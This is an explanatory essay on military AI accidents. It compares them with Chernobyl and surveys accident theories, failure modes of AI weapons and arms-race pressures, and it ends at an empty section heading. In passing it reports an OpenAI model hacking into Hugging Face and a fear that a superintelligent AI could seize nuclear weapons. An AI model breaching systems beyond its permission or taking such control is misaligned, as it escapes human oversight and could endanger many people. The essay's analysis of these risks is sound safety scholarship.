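# Military AI accidents as a route to catastrophe, and the warning of an "AI Chernobyl" from Russia

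## What is meant by an "AI Chernobyl"?

An "AI Chernobyl" is a large, visible disaster caused by the unintended failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The name comes from the nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Computer scientists, company heads and journalists used the phrase often in 2026, mostly for cyberattacks, power cuts and the public anger that would follow them. The military version concerns failures in the AI that armed forces now use to sort intelligence, propose targets and guide drones. Such a failure can kill people directly and can also lead another state to shoot back.

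How well the comparison fits depends on what happened at Chernobyl in 1986. The popular account, that reckless operators switched off the safety systems, is outdated.

### The accident

The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. A nuclear station's pumps still need power when the outside supply fails, and the reactors' designers meant to draw some of that power from the turbine as it spun down. Trials on the neighbouring unit in 1982 showed that the current did not last long enough, and Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without a test of this arrangement. After further attempts in 1984 and 1985, the staff tried again in April 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) is the standard account of the accident. In it, a group of safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their 1986 findings. Specialists call the report INSAG-7, after the group's initials.

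Operators began to lower the reactor's power in the early hours of 25 April. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required, and the controller of the Kiev power grid asked them to postpone the test. The reactor ran at about half power until 23:10. Shortly after midnight, during a switch between control systems, the power collapsed to 30 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. The operators raised it to 200 by pulling nearly all the control rods out of the core, and went ahead with the test at that level.

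Two features of the reactor, a type called the RBMK, now mattered. Steam bubbles in its cooling water could speed up the chain reaction, and the extra power then made more steam. The second feature was in the rods meant to stop the reaction, each of which carried a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water, which also absorbs neutrons, out of the bottom of the channel. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and for the first seconds of an emergency shutdown, or "scram", they made the lower part of the core more reactive. Engineers call this a "positive scram".

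The test began at 01:23:04, and an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40. Alarms for a runaway rise in power came three seconds later, and an alarm for a ruptured fuel channel came six seconds after that. The IAEA's advisers left open what started the surge, though they thought the control rods were probably decisive. The Chornobyl nuclear power plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, treats the shutdown as the direct trigger.

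Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the effect of the rods in 1983, three years before the accident. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants, promised design changes and proposed procedural limits, but the changes were never made and the limits never came into force. According to IAEA advisers, the general view was that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The operators at Chernobyl could not easily tell that they had. The most important quantity was the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of control still in the core. The rules required at least 15, but a calculation after the accident gave 8. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. The operators thought the limit was there to keep the power evenly spread, and nobody had taught them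 that it also governed whether the emergency shutdown would work.

The advisers changed their minds about the disabled protections. In 1986 a Soviet delegation had blamed the operators almost entirely, and the advisers found this plausible. Six years later they accepted that the chief engineer had authorised the disconnection of the emergency cooling, and judged that it had no effect on the explosion. The operators had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped. The rules required them to block it at low power, and if it had been active the reactor might still have exploded, half a minute sooner. The advisers still thought the crew's conduct "most ill judged", above all the decision to rewrite the test on the spot. But they shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and to a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. *Three Decades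 after Chernobyl*, a scholarly reassessment, shows that the two Soviet reports they attached as annexes break with the 1986 account more sharply than the advisers did. Nikolai Shteynberg, who chaired the inquiry behind one of those reports, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the official who appointed him had warned of serious political consequences.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on a Saturday. Serhii Plokhy, a historian at Harvard, recalled in OKO.press' *Jeśli Rosja się zmieniła, to tylko na gorsze*, an interview with the Polish news site, that he, like nearly everyone else in the country, heard of it two days later, mainly through news from Sweden. Wyatt Andrews, then the Moscow correspondent for CBS, said in Adevărul's *Bătălia pentru adevăr în primele zile de la Cernobîl*, an interview with the Romanian newspaper, that managers at a Swedish nuclear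 plant kept their scientists from coming in to work because they feared that the leak was theirs. The Soviet government kept silent until Monday evening. Plokhy attributes part of the secrecy to the reactor's military origins, since Soviet engineers had adapted it from a design for making weapons plutonium.

### The toll

*Chernobyl* (2005), the World Health Organization's release on a large United Nations study, attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation as of mid-2005, most of them among rescue workers, and estimated that the total could eventually reach 4,000. A year later, UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* gave a figure of up to 9,000 excess cancer deaths, along with about 5,000 thyroid cancers already diagnosed in people who were children or adolescents at the time of the accident.

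These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they count different people. Nuclear Engineering International breaks the 4,000 down into 47 emergency workers, nine children who died of thyroid cancer, and about 3,940 projected cancer deaths among the roughly 586,000 people with the highest exposure: emergency and recovery workers, evacuees, and residents of the most contaminated districts. The 9,000 also includes deaths among people in less contaminated areas. Nearly all of these deaths are projections. A cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer, so nobody can identify individual victims. Epidemiologists instead estimate the doses, multiply them by a risk per unit of dose, and add up the results over a population. If even a tiny dose carries a tiny risk, then counting a larger population, such as all of Ukraine and Belarus or all of Europe, adds deaths that no one could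 observe.

The death toll is disputed. The trade magazine calls claims of tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths exaggerated. openDemocracy's *Chernobyl's death toll* objects that the 2005 release wrongly presented 4,000 as the definitive total for the whole accident. That objection is correct, since the WHO's own figure more than doubled within a year once the count included more people. "Chernobyl-scale" can therefore mean dozens of deaths or many thousands, depending on what one counts.

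### What carries over to AI

Haste is the part of the Chernobyl comparison that most clearly applies to military AI. The grid's need for electricity delayed a test from the afternoon until night, when the reactor was in worse condition, and the crew chose to improvise the test rather than abandon it. An armed force at war, or racing a rival, has stronger reasons than a power company to field a system first and examine it later.

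The comparison also applies to hidden flaws. Chernobyl's designers knew about the control rod defect, but that knowledge did not reach the people running the plant. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had pointed to related weaknesses, but the Chernobyl staff did not know its causes. Knowledge of a flaw in a military AI system could likewise fail to pass between a software supplier, a procurement office and a drone crew, especially given military secrecy.

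Security analysts have drawn this parallel for some years. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens with Chernobyl, describing how flawed design and operator mistakes led to a disaster that an authoritarian government made worse by bungling the crisis. It also argues that the superpowers' arms race had drawn attention away from ordinary safety.

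The last similarity is that both can cause harm across borders, though the harm can spread differently. Wind carried Chernobyl's fallout to Sweden regardless of what people there decided. Harm from a military AI failure might cross a border physically too, as a stray missile does, but it might also spread through the decisions of people in the other country.

Other features of Chernobyl do not carry over to AI. Every RBMK reactor had the defective control rods, but the defect led to disaster at only one plant, under the conditions of that night. Copies of one AI model can run on thousands of machines and receive the same confusing input on the same day, so there may be no single site to seal off. However, operators who notice the problem in time can switch off or correct all the copies together, whereas the rods' graphite sections could not be fixed in every reactor at once.

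The reactor's physics was also well understood, and this difference from AI may matter more. After the accident, Western analysts found that the published explanation did not quite reproduce the recorded surge. They worked out the concealed flaw, the positive scram, from equations and a few measurements, and proposed it publicly before Soviet experts admitted to it in 1987. Soviet engineers could then apply definite remedies to the remaining reactors, including extra neutron absorbers, a faster shutdown and a control-room display of the reactivity margin. No comparable theory exists for large neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Investigators can test a network and partly trace what goes on inside it, but they cannot yet calculate from its design how it will respond to an input unlike any it has processed.

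### A kind of failure or a shock

So far Chernobyl has stood for a kind of failure: a complex machine, a flaw that someone knew about, pressure to carry on, and concealment afterwards. But most people who speak publicly of an AI Chernobyl mean a shock bad enough to change what the public will tolerate and what governments will do, and they care little about how it happens.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV in February 2026 that the head of a leading AI company, whom he did not name, had said to him in private that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell repeated the story in a later podcast, which Gardels quotes at length in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. He said the executive does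 not expect governments to step in before such a disaster, and thinks that without one a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe will come later. The remark is good evidence of how people use the phrase, but weak evidence about the industry as a whole because it is second-hand and anonymous.

Russell's host on that podcast asked what the disaster might look like. According to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell described either a cyberattack that cuts off a whole country's electricity, or its banking and payments, for weeks, or an engineered pathogen. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars, and that Covid killed 20 million and cost 16 trillion, so the term covers disasters of very different sizes.

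Others fear the same shock that Russell's executive half hopes for. In June 2026 Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a conference in Beijing by video link that almost everyone in AI agrees that AI does not need a Chernobyl moment. Bai (2026), in *USA e Cina si combattono su tutto, tranne che sul rischio IA*, an Italian report of the event, takes him to mean that a single catastrophe could end public consent to the technology, as many people think the 1986 accident did for civilian nuclear power. This is the natural reading, but it comes from journalists, and Mediafax's *Cercetătorii se tem că ar putea urma o catastrofă globală*, a Romanian report, points out that Casper did not develop the analogy. Company leaders have the same worry, according to reporting in The Economist that Futurism summarised. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist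 at Oxford, prefers a comparison with the Hindenburg, whose fire put an end to airships. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing the American outlet Axios, reported that by October Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for a first AI disaster, most probably a cyberattack on banks, the internet, or power and water supplies, that would bring harsh restrictions.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told The Guardian in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He added that this might make people pay attention. His examples were an AI-powered attack on electricity generation and a week-long stoppage of the financial system, not a nuclear accident or a battlefield event. Landymore presents the two examples as one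 chain of events, while Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* treats them as separate.

Later that month Hinton repeated the forecast in an interview with the British broadcaster Channel 4 News, which the interviewer reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to a Bulgarian report of the interview, Dir.bg's *"Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*, Hinton likened this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, as a warning before a worse disaster. The comparison fits, because the head of the IAEA wrote in 1992 that the Soviet Union had failed to act on the lessons of Three Mile Island. In the same interview, Hinton raised the separate fear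 that a superintelligent AI might get hold of nuclear weapons and turn them on humanity.

Several of these examples are attacks rather than accidents. If criminals use AI to black out a country, the shock may be like Chernobyl, but the lessons of the reactor accident (informing the operators, fixing the control rods, strengthening the regulator) have little to do with it. Conversely, a military AI accident like Chernobyl might never shock the public, because the public might never hear what caused it.

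### What the military version adds

Military use most obviously adds weapons. Faulty software at a power company can only do harm indirectly, for example by cutting off a hospital's electricity. A faulty targeting system is already connected to explosives, and because its ordinary function is to kill, an error may look the same as normal operation from outside.

A military AI accident also differs from Chernobyl because an opponent may mistake it for an attack. If a drone or missile crosses a frontier by mistake, the other side has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether it was sent on purpose and whether more will follow. The Swedes who detected Chernobyl's fallout had to work out where it came from, but not whether Moscow had sent it deliberately. The danger can also start when a country's own system misreports what the other side is doing, as in the episode that *AI Almost Started a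 U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) described in September.

Military records are also secret by default. During the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. That is more than three times the number of deaths that the WHO could attribute directly to Chernobyl's radiation by 2005. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that the United States has not disclosed whether AI played a part, so outsiders cannot tell whether to count the strike as an AI accident. The revised account of Chernobyl took six years and a change in political conditions.

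A *military AI accident* is harm from a military AI system that nobody in command intended. It differs from *misuse*, in which someone uses a working system for a purpose it should not serve, and from a *deliberate attack*, in which someone uses the system to cause harm intentionally. The three need different remedies, since better testing can help prevent accidents but won't stop a commander who has the wrong aim.

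An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Software from the American company Shield AI, meant for Ukrainian drones, meets or nearly meets this definition, depending on how its users set it up. People specify what to attack, and the drones should then be able to divide up the targets and attack them on their own when jamming cuts the radio link. Dahm (2026), in *AI-controlled weapons are here and scary*, contrasts these drones with Ukraine's ground robots, which move and spot the enemy by themselves while a soldier decides whether to fire.

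That soldier is a human "in the loop", meaning the system cannot use force until a person approves. Defenders of *decision-support systems* usually use the same phrase. These systems are software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Israel's Habsora and Lavender are the best-known examples. Arab News reports that Israeli analysts went from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day with such systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

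He may well be right, but the statement covers only who gives final approval, not how much time that person has, what they can see, or how often they refuse. If one officer had to approve 100 targets in a ten-hour shift, each would get six minutes. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suspects that people who find the phrase reassuring have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's missile alarm to be false. The operator who pressed the button at Chernobyl was also in the loop, but nothing on his panel could have shown him what the button would do. Vzglyad's *Каким может быть «Чернобыль» искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian essay for the disaster's fortieth anniversary, identifies the gravest danger as recommendations that a person signs without checking.

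*Nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, is the system of sensors, people, communication links and procedures used to detect a nuclear attack and transmit launch orders. In 2024 the United States and China stated jointly that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. Their statement does not rule out AI decision support earlier in the process, where software might help to judge whether an attack is under way.

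### Three cases at the edge

Suppose a drone destroys a bus that its software mistook for an armoured vehicle. If the drone chose the target itself, this is clearly a military AI accident. It is also one if a decision-support system mislabelled the bus and an officer approved the strike, because the officer intended to hit an armoured vehicle and the system misidentified the bus as one. If a pilot steering by camera makes the same mistake unaided, it is an accident but not an AI accident. Destroying one bus would not be an "AI Chernobyl" in any of these cases unless the error recurred across many drones or the bus belonged to a state that responded with force.

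If an enemy hacks the drone and flies it into a crowd, that is a deliberate attack with a stolen weapon, because someone intended it, even though nobody in the owner's command did. Jamming is harder to classify. If the enemy only meant to blind the drone, and the drone then attacked whatever its software could still detect, no one on either side chose the victims. That counts as an accident, even though a hostile act caused it. The people under the drone cannot tell these cases apart, and their government cannot at first either.

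The hardest case to classify is the commander who knows that the system is wrong one time in ten and uses it anyway. At 100 targets a day, the commander expects an average of ten wrong targets daily, though he or she wants none of them. If the resulting deaths counted as accidents, anyone could have foreseen deaths classed as accidents by choosing an unreliable enough system. Harm within an error rate that a commander knowingly accepted is therefore better treated as the result of a choice, and closer to misuse. But harm can still be accidental when people knew about the flaw that caused it. The RBMK's designers knew about the flaw in the control rods but misjudged its possible effects, and Chernobyl was still an accident. The same applies to the commander if the true error rate in the field turns out to be one in three, or if one of the ten expected errors hits a neighbouring country's convoy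 and starts an exchange of fire that no one had anticipated.

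## Why would military AI fail in ways that testing misses?

Testing catches most faults in weapons before armed forces field them. The faults it misses tend to appear only when parts of a system interact in ways nobody planned, or when conditions in the field differ from those in the tests. Sociologists studied accidents like these long before weapons contained neural networks, and writers on military AI have borrowed their theories.

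### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, partly in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have *interactive complexity*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators can neither see nor foresee. They also have *tight coupling*, meaning that there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because the system's structure will eventually produce one, though they may still be very rare.

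Paul Scharre of CNAS retells Perrow's main example, the accident at Three Mile Island, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). A seal in the cooling system leaked, and moisture got into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that the reactor needed. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag hung over the light that showed its position. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed, but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. In a control room with some 2,000 alarms, the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Any of these faults would have been easy to prevent, but Perrow argued that nobody could have listed the combination beforehand.

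Perrow also thought that better management could not remove the danger. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because a small mishap spreads fast and everyone must respond in step. But if the system is also complex, only people on the spot understand what their part of it is doing, so control needs to be decentralised. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that an organisation cannot be both centralised and decentralised at once. Perrow concluded that some systems are too dangerous to exist, and he repeated this in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011).

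Perrow did not count Chernobyl as a normal accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that he blamed serious management failures. In an essay for The Montreal Review, also called *Normal Accidents*, he reserved the term for accidents where everyone tries hard to be safe and separate failures still combine into a cascade. Chernobyl does not meet that condition, because the crew rewrote a reactor test in the middle of the night. The boundary is hard to draw, though. The essay also excludes the 2011 Fukushima meltdown, but Perrow's 2011 article had used Fukushima to illustrate the kind of disaster that normal accidents produce, and Scharre classes it as a normal accident.

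In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory against its main rival, using the record of American nuclear forces. He found that Perrow's account better fitted the false alarms and near-accidents. Warning systems, airborne bombers and command posts were so closely linked that a small fault or slip could spread through the whole network. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article by Jeffrey Ding, gives an example from 1979, when data from a training tape helped cause American warning computers to report that a large Soviet attack had begun. Nuclear forces are a hard test of the theory because few organisations have spent more on avoiding accidents. But there is no known case of an accidental war, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), so the same record can also support the view that some organisations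 manage extreme hazards well.

### Organisations that rarely fail

That view is *high-reliability theory*. In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that do dangerous work every day and have few accidents. Their best example was the American aircraft carrier. According to US Navy figures in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015.

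In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described flight operations at sea as the most extreme activity they had studied. They found that nobody on or off the ship knew every task a safe launch required, so the work was split among small groups that had to keep in constant touch. They expected a rigid chain of command and were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked beneath it. This flexibility is the theory's answer to Perrow's dilemma, because authority can sit at the top in routine operations and pass to whoever sees the danger when something goes wrong.

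The fall from 776 to seven is in raw counts for naval aircraft, not rates per flight, and engines, aircraft and ships improved over those six decades. *Organizing for Reliability* also notes that the researchers observed units within larger organisations, and that a flight deck may not be typical of its navy. Reliability can also disappear quickly. The American submarine Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing boat after crew members failed to question their captain, and APSF (2003), a newsletter on anaesthesia safety, judged that the submarine's culture had gone from high to low reliability within hours.

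The more serious difficulty for AI is that high-reliability organisations learn from small mistakes. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft day after day and can see a near miss. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation wherever errors could have serious consequences. This advice is sound, but it assumes that people can recognise a near miss. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, doubts that they always can, because an opaque system may come close to a disastrous output without leaving any sign.

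*Machine Failing* argues that both theories start too late, when the weapon is already in service. Military software usually goes through a "waterfall" process: officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds to them, and soldiers try the result only near the end, when changes are expensive. One study of military aviation mishaps estimated that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made in the initial concept stage. Ding's clearest example is the Patriot battery that missed an Iraqi missile in 1991, which then killed 28 people. The cause was a timing error that specialists already knew about but did not expect to matter in use. The error was foreseeable, and a better crew could not have fixed it. Of the three accounts, this one comes closest to Chernobyl, where engineers knew about the problem with the control rods and the operators did not.

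### From reactors to autonomous weapons

Scharre applied Perrow's theory to weapons by asking how much harm a weapon can do between when it starts to fail and when somebody stops it. He calls this its damage potential. It depends on the weapon's warhead, number of shots, speed and range, and on the delay before a person can intervene.

He compares three weapons that attack radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has already chosen. An Israeli Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours and dives on whatever radar it finds. A future drone might carry several missiles and search for 8 to 24 hours. If all three had the same flaw and mistook civilian objects for enemy radars, the HARM could hit one wrong object close to where its crew aimed it, the Harpy could hit one anywhere in a wide area, and the drone could keep attacking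 until it ran out of missiles. A person approving each of the drone's shots might not prevent the first mistake but could stop the drone from repeating it.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, goes further and argues that AI may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power, because neural networks are opaque and often act faster than a reactor does. He warns that even safeguards can add to the danger, since an automatic monitor can itself fail unnoticed and operators who rely on it may take more risks. He allows for exceptions where a slow institution, such as a court, gives people time to catch mistakes before the software's output takes effect. He also excepts medicine and transport, where everyone wants the system to work and so has reason to share lessons. A battlefield offers neither that delay nor that shared interest.

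Maas applied the argument to arms control in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), which draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first two are that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can help bring about agreements. The third is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents, which makes assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. Diplomats use that phrase for the demand that a person, not a machine, effectively decide on the use of force.

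Perrow's theory of reactor accidents fits a network in which sensors, software and automatic defences feed into one another, but it fits a single drone poorly. If image-recognition software mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, one component has failed, and Perrow distinguished such failures from normal accidents. How tightly a system is coupled also depends partly on how people choose to use it. Software that proposes targets leaves plenty of slack if an officer has a day to check them, but that slack disappears if the officer has six minutes for each.

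Calling such accidents "inevitable" also does not show how often they will happen. Scharre accepts that nobody can reliably predict their rate, and a disaster bound to happen once in a thousand years calls for a different policy from one bound to happen within ten. Perrow's argument also applies only when everyone is trying hard to play safe. If an army rushes a system into service, an accident may simply be the result of bad management, which people can correct.

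Maas's verdict on human control is therefore too sweeping if it means that a person in the loop adds nothing. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases, tracks friendly aircraft and automatically blocks fire towards them. A person still confirms that each target is a rocket or mortar round. Scharre considers this a good division of labour, and it is, as long as the operator has information besides the computer's classification and enough time to use it. He concedes in his own study that a supervisor of a very fast system may only appear to be in control.

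### How the software fails

Many of the ways a neural network can fail have little to do with Perrow's theory of accidents. A network learns from examples, and its performance can drop sharply on inputs unlike them, a problem engineers call brittleness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Broader training data helps, but repeated testing in one place can undo the benefit. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it does well on a test range in temperate Europe, they may fit it to that range and make it worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes.

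An enemy can also look for inputs that the software gets wrong. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which networks were shown images that look like static or wavy lines to a person, and identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that training on such images reduced the weakness without removing it. They add that an enemy might tamper with the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing. Simpler tricks would work on simpler weapons. Anyone who knows that a Harpy dives on radar signals could draw one to a hospital by switching on a transmitter beside it. Armies have always used decoys, but a soldier who discovers one can warn the next unit, while every copy of the software will make the same mistake until somebody corrects it.

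Language models can fail by stating something false as fluently as something true. Scale AI, an American company, has demonstrated a model called Defense Llama for command, targeting and the synthesis of reports. If a system of this type condensed 40 patrol reports and included a missile launcher that none of them mentioned, evaluators in a test could catch the error by comparing the summary with the reports. Staff at a wartime headquarters would want the summary because they had no time to read the reports. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, considers generative AI unfit for weapons, partly because it can make false statements. Some of her evidence concerns the weak spatial reasoning of GPT-4, which is a poor guide to the far more capable models of late 2026. Her concern about false statements is more relevant to these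 newer models, because people check a model's output less often when it rarely invents things.

This habit of not checking is automation bias, and it contributed when a Patriot crew approved shooting down a British aircraft in 2003. Suppose that software picks a wrong target once in 1,000 selections and an alert reviewer catches nine out of ten of these errors, so that one wrong target gets through in every 10,000 selections. If the reviewer starts approving everything after some months of good results, the rate rises to one in 1,000, even though the software is the same. A test can miss this because a trial with fresh, attentive crews would measure only the lower rate. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects the bias to be worst early in a technology's life, when people think that it works better than it does. Later they may trust it less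 than it deserves.

Finally, systems that work well alone can fail together. War on the Rocks warns of accidents when armed forces add complex new functions to existing command systems. A force with 30 systems has 435 possible pairs to test, not counting larger groups or interactions with the enemy's equipment. Scharre compares the problem to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when an American share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. The regulators' first report blamed a large automated sale that set off high-speed trading programs. Later investigations disputed that account, but most agree that the programs at least made the fall worse. Nobody could have tested the combination, because rival traders do not show one another their algorithms, and neither do rival armies. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed patrol system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots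 for an attack and returns fire. If the other side had a similar system, the exchange could become what Scharre has called a "flash war".

### Why war is hard to test for

Testing can miss a failure even when the condition that triggers it is well known. When eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a problem that tests had not revealed.

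War adds conditions that a test range cannot reproduce. The enemy chooses where and how to fight, and has an incentive to choose conditions the tests left out. Some events are so rare that a system has to learn about them from simulations, as Horowitz notes of a network meant to recognise a nuclear attack. Trials can also mislead because of the way engineers set them up. *Machine Failing* cites the historian Rebecca Slayton's finding that missile defences need very different software settings for field tests and for real use.

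Self-driving cars show how many problems can appear only after release, and unlike weapons they leave a public record. In Cummings's analysis of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023, half probably happened because the car braked for an obstacle that was not there and was hit from behind. Another 33% involved unexpected behaviour by other road users. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the remaining 17%, which involved missed objects or bad plans. These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, so they do not show whether the cars are more or less safe than human drivers. But developers failed to anticipate the most common kinds of crash despite years of work, even though the other drivers were not trying to cause accidents.

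Cummings concludes that weapons need physical test ranges as well as simulation, but she writes that the United States has substantially cut its AI testing staff. Armed forces would also benefit from learning from one another's accidents, as airlines did when they introduced more automation in the 1990s, but they rarely publish their failures.

Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that a weapon errs less than once in 10,000 engagements, testers would need to see about 30,000 engagements in a row without an error. They could run that many in simulation, but almost certainly not on a live range. The result would also hold only for conditions like those of the trials.

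Inspecting the software cannot yet rule out the failures that testing misses. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with missile inspection. The Soviet SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement would convince experts that a neural network will not do something harmful later.

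### One error in 10,000

An error rate of one in 10,000 sounds safe. Suppose that a weapon attacks the wrong target that often, and that its engagements are independent of one another, like rolls of a die. Each has a 0.9999 chance of going right. The chance that 10,000 of them all go right is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times:

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

A campaign that averages one error has a 63% chance of at least one, about a 26% chance of two or more, and less than a 1 in 250 chance of five or more. The risk depends on the number of opportunities for error, not the number of shots, which is why the Pentagon's science advisers stressed that Patriot batteries in Iraq could have had millions of encounters with friendly aircraft.

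Copies of the same program share the same flaws, so their errors can't be assumed to be independent. For example, a force might fight 10,000 engagements a day using one program with a flaw that matters only in a certain kind of dust haze, which occurs on one day in 100. On hazy days the program picks the wrong target in one engagement in 100, and on other days it makes no errors. Its long-run error rate is one in 10,000. If errors were independent at that rate, there would be a 63% chance of at least one on any given day, and a day with 100 would practically never happen. With the shared flaw, the chance of any error on a given day is only 1%, but a day with errors has about 100 wrong targets.

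The flaw is also harder to find. Testers who spent 50 days on the range would have a 61% chance of never encountering the haze, in which case they would record no failures. Copies of a program all share the same flaw, which is the strongest reason to treat autonomous weapons differently from human crews and is central to Scharre's case. He argues that people err in different ways, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. He may overstate the contrast, since soldiers share training and orders and can share bad habits, though not as exactly as copies of a program share a flaw.

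The damage on the hazy day depends on how soon somebody notices the errors. If commanders see the pattern after ten errors and can call the weapons back, the other 90 never happen. But they might not be able to call back Harpies that are already in the air.

### Do rivals cut corners?

Many writers fear that competition will push armed forces to deploy AI despite known limits like these. CNAS (2021) observes that militaries do not want to field worse equipment than their rivals, so they tend to pursue any technology that might help them fight. Maas argues that a race puts strong pressure on states to deploy barely tested systems, even if their leaders want to be careful. The pressure does not require an arms race in the strict sense. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre denied that military AI was in one, but he still thought the competition risky.

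Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, blame talk of a race as much as the race itself. They argue that companies use this talk to justify looser standards than engineers apply to other dangerous systems. They point out that during the Cold War, when the arms race was real, American engineers worked out methods for setting acceptable levels of nuclear risk. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. This shows that rivalry need not destroy safety standards, though a limit for power stations is weak evidence about weapons. The Soviet Union was in the same arms race but had a weak regulator overseeing Chernobyl, so institutions seem to have mattered at least as much as the race did.

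The opposing argument is that soldiers have their own reasons to avoid weapons that may hit their own side or fail when needed. Horowitz and colleagues expected in 2019 that cautious government bureaucracies would not lead in adopting machine learning, least of all in nuclear operations. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from an American defence research organisation, rated the danger from the most common worries as low, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that has other checks.

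Seven or eight years later, the prediction of caution looks more accurate for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. According to Arab News's figures, Israeli analysts using AI have produced as many targets in a day as they once did in two years, and Ukraine is receiving software that lets drones attack without a radio link. Those who distrust a weapon may also have no say in whether they get it. *Machine Failing* quotes an army psychologist whose tests showed that an early Patriot control panel was prone to error. The psychologist recalls that the army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

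Caution also depends on seeing failures. Commanders will soon stop trusting a drone that attacks their own troops, but they may never learn that it has been hitting the wrong people far behind enemy lines. A flaw like the one in the haze causes on average one bad day for every 99 good ones, so a sensible commander who judged the weapon by its record would trust it more every week. Fear can also outweigh caution. Horowitz thinks nuclear-armed states are most likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they doubt they could still retaliate after a first strike.

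## What have real accidents and near misses shown?

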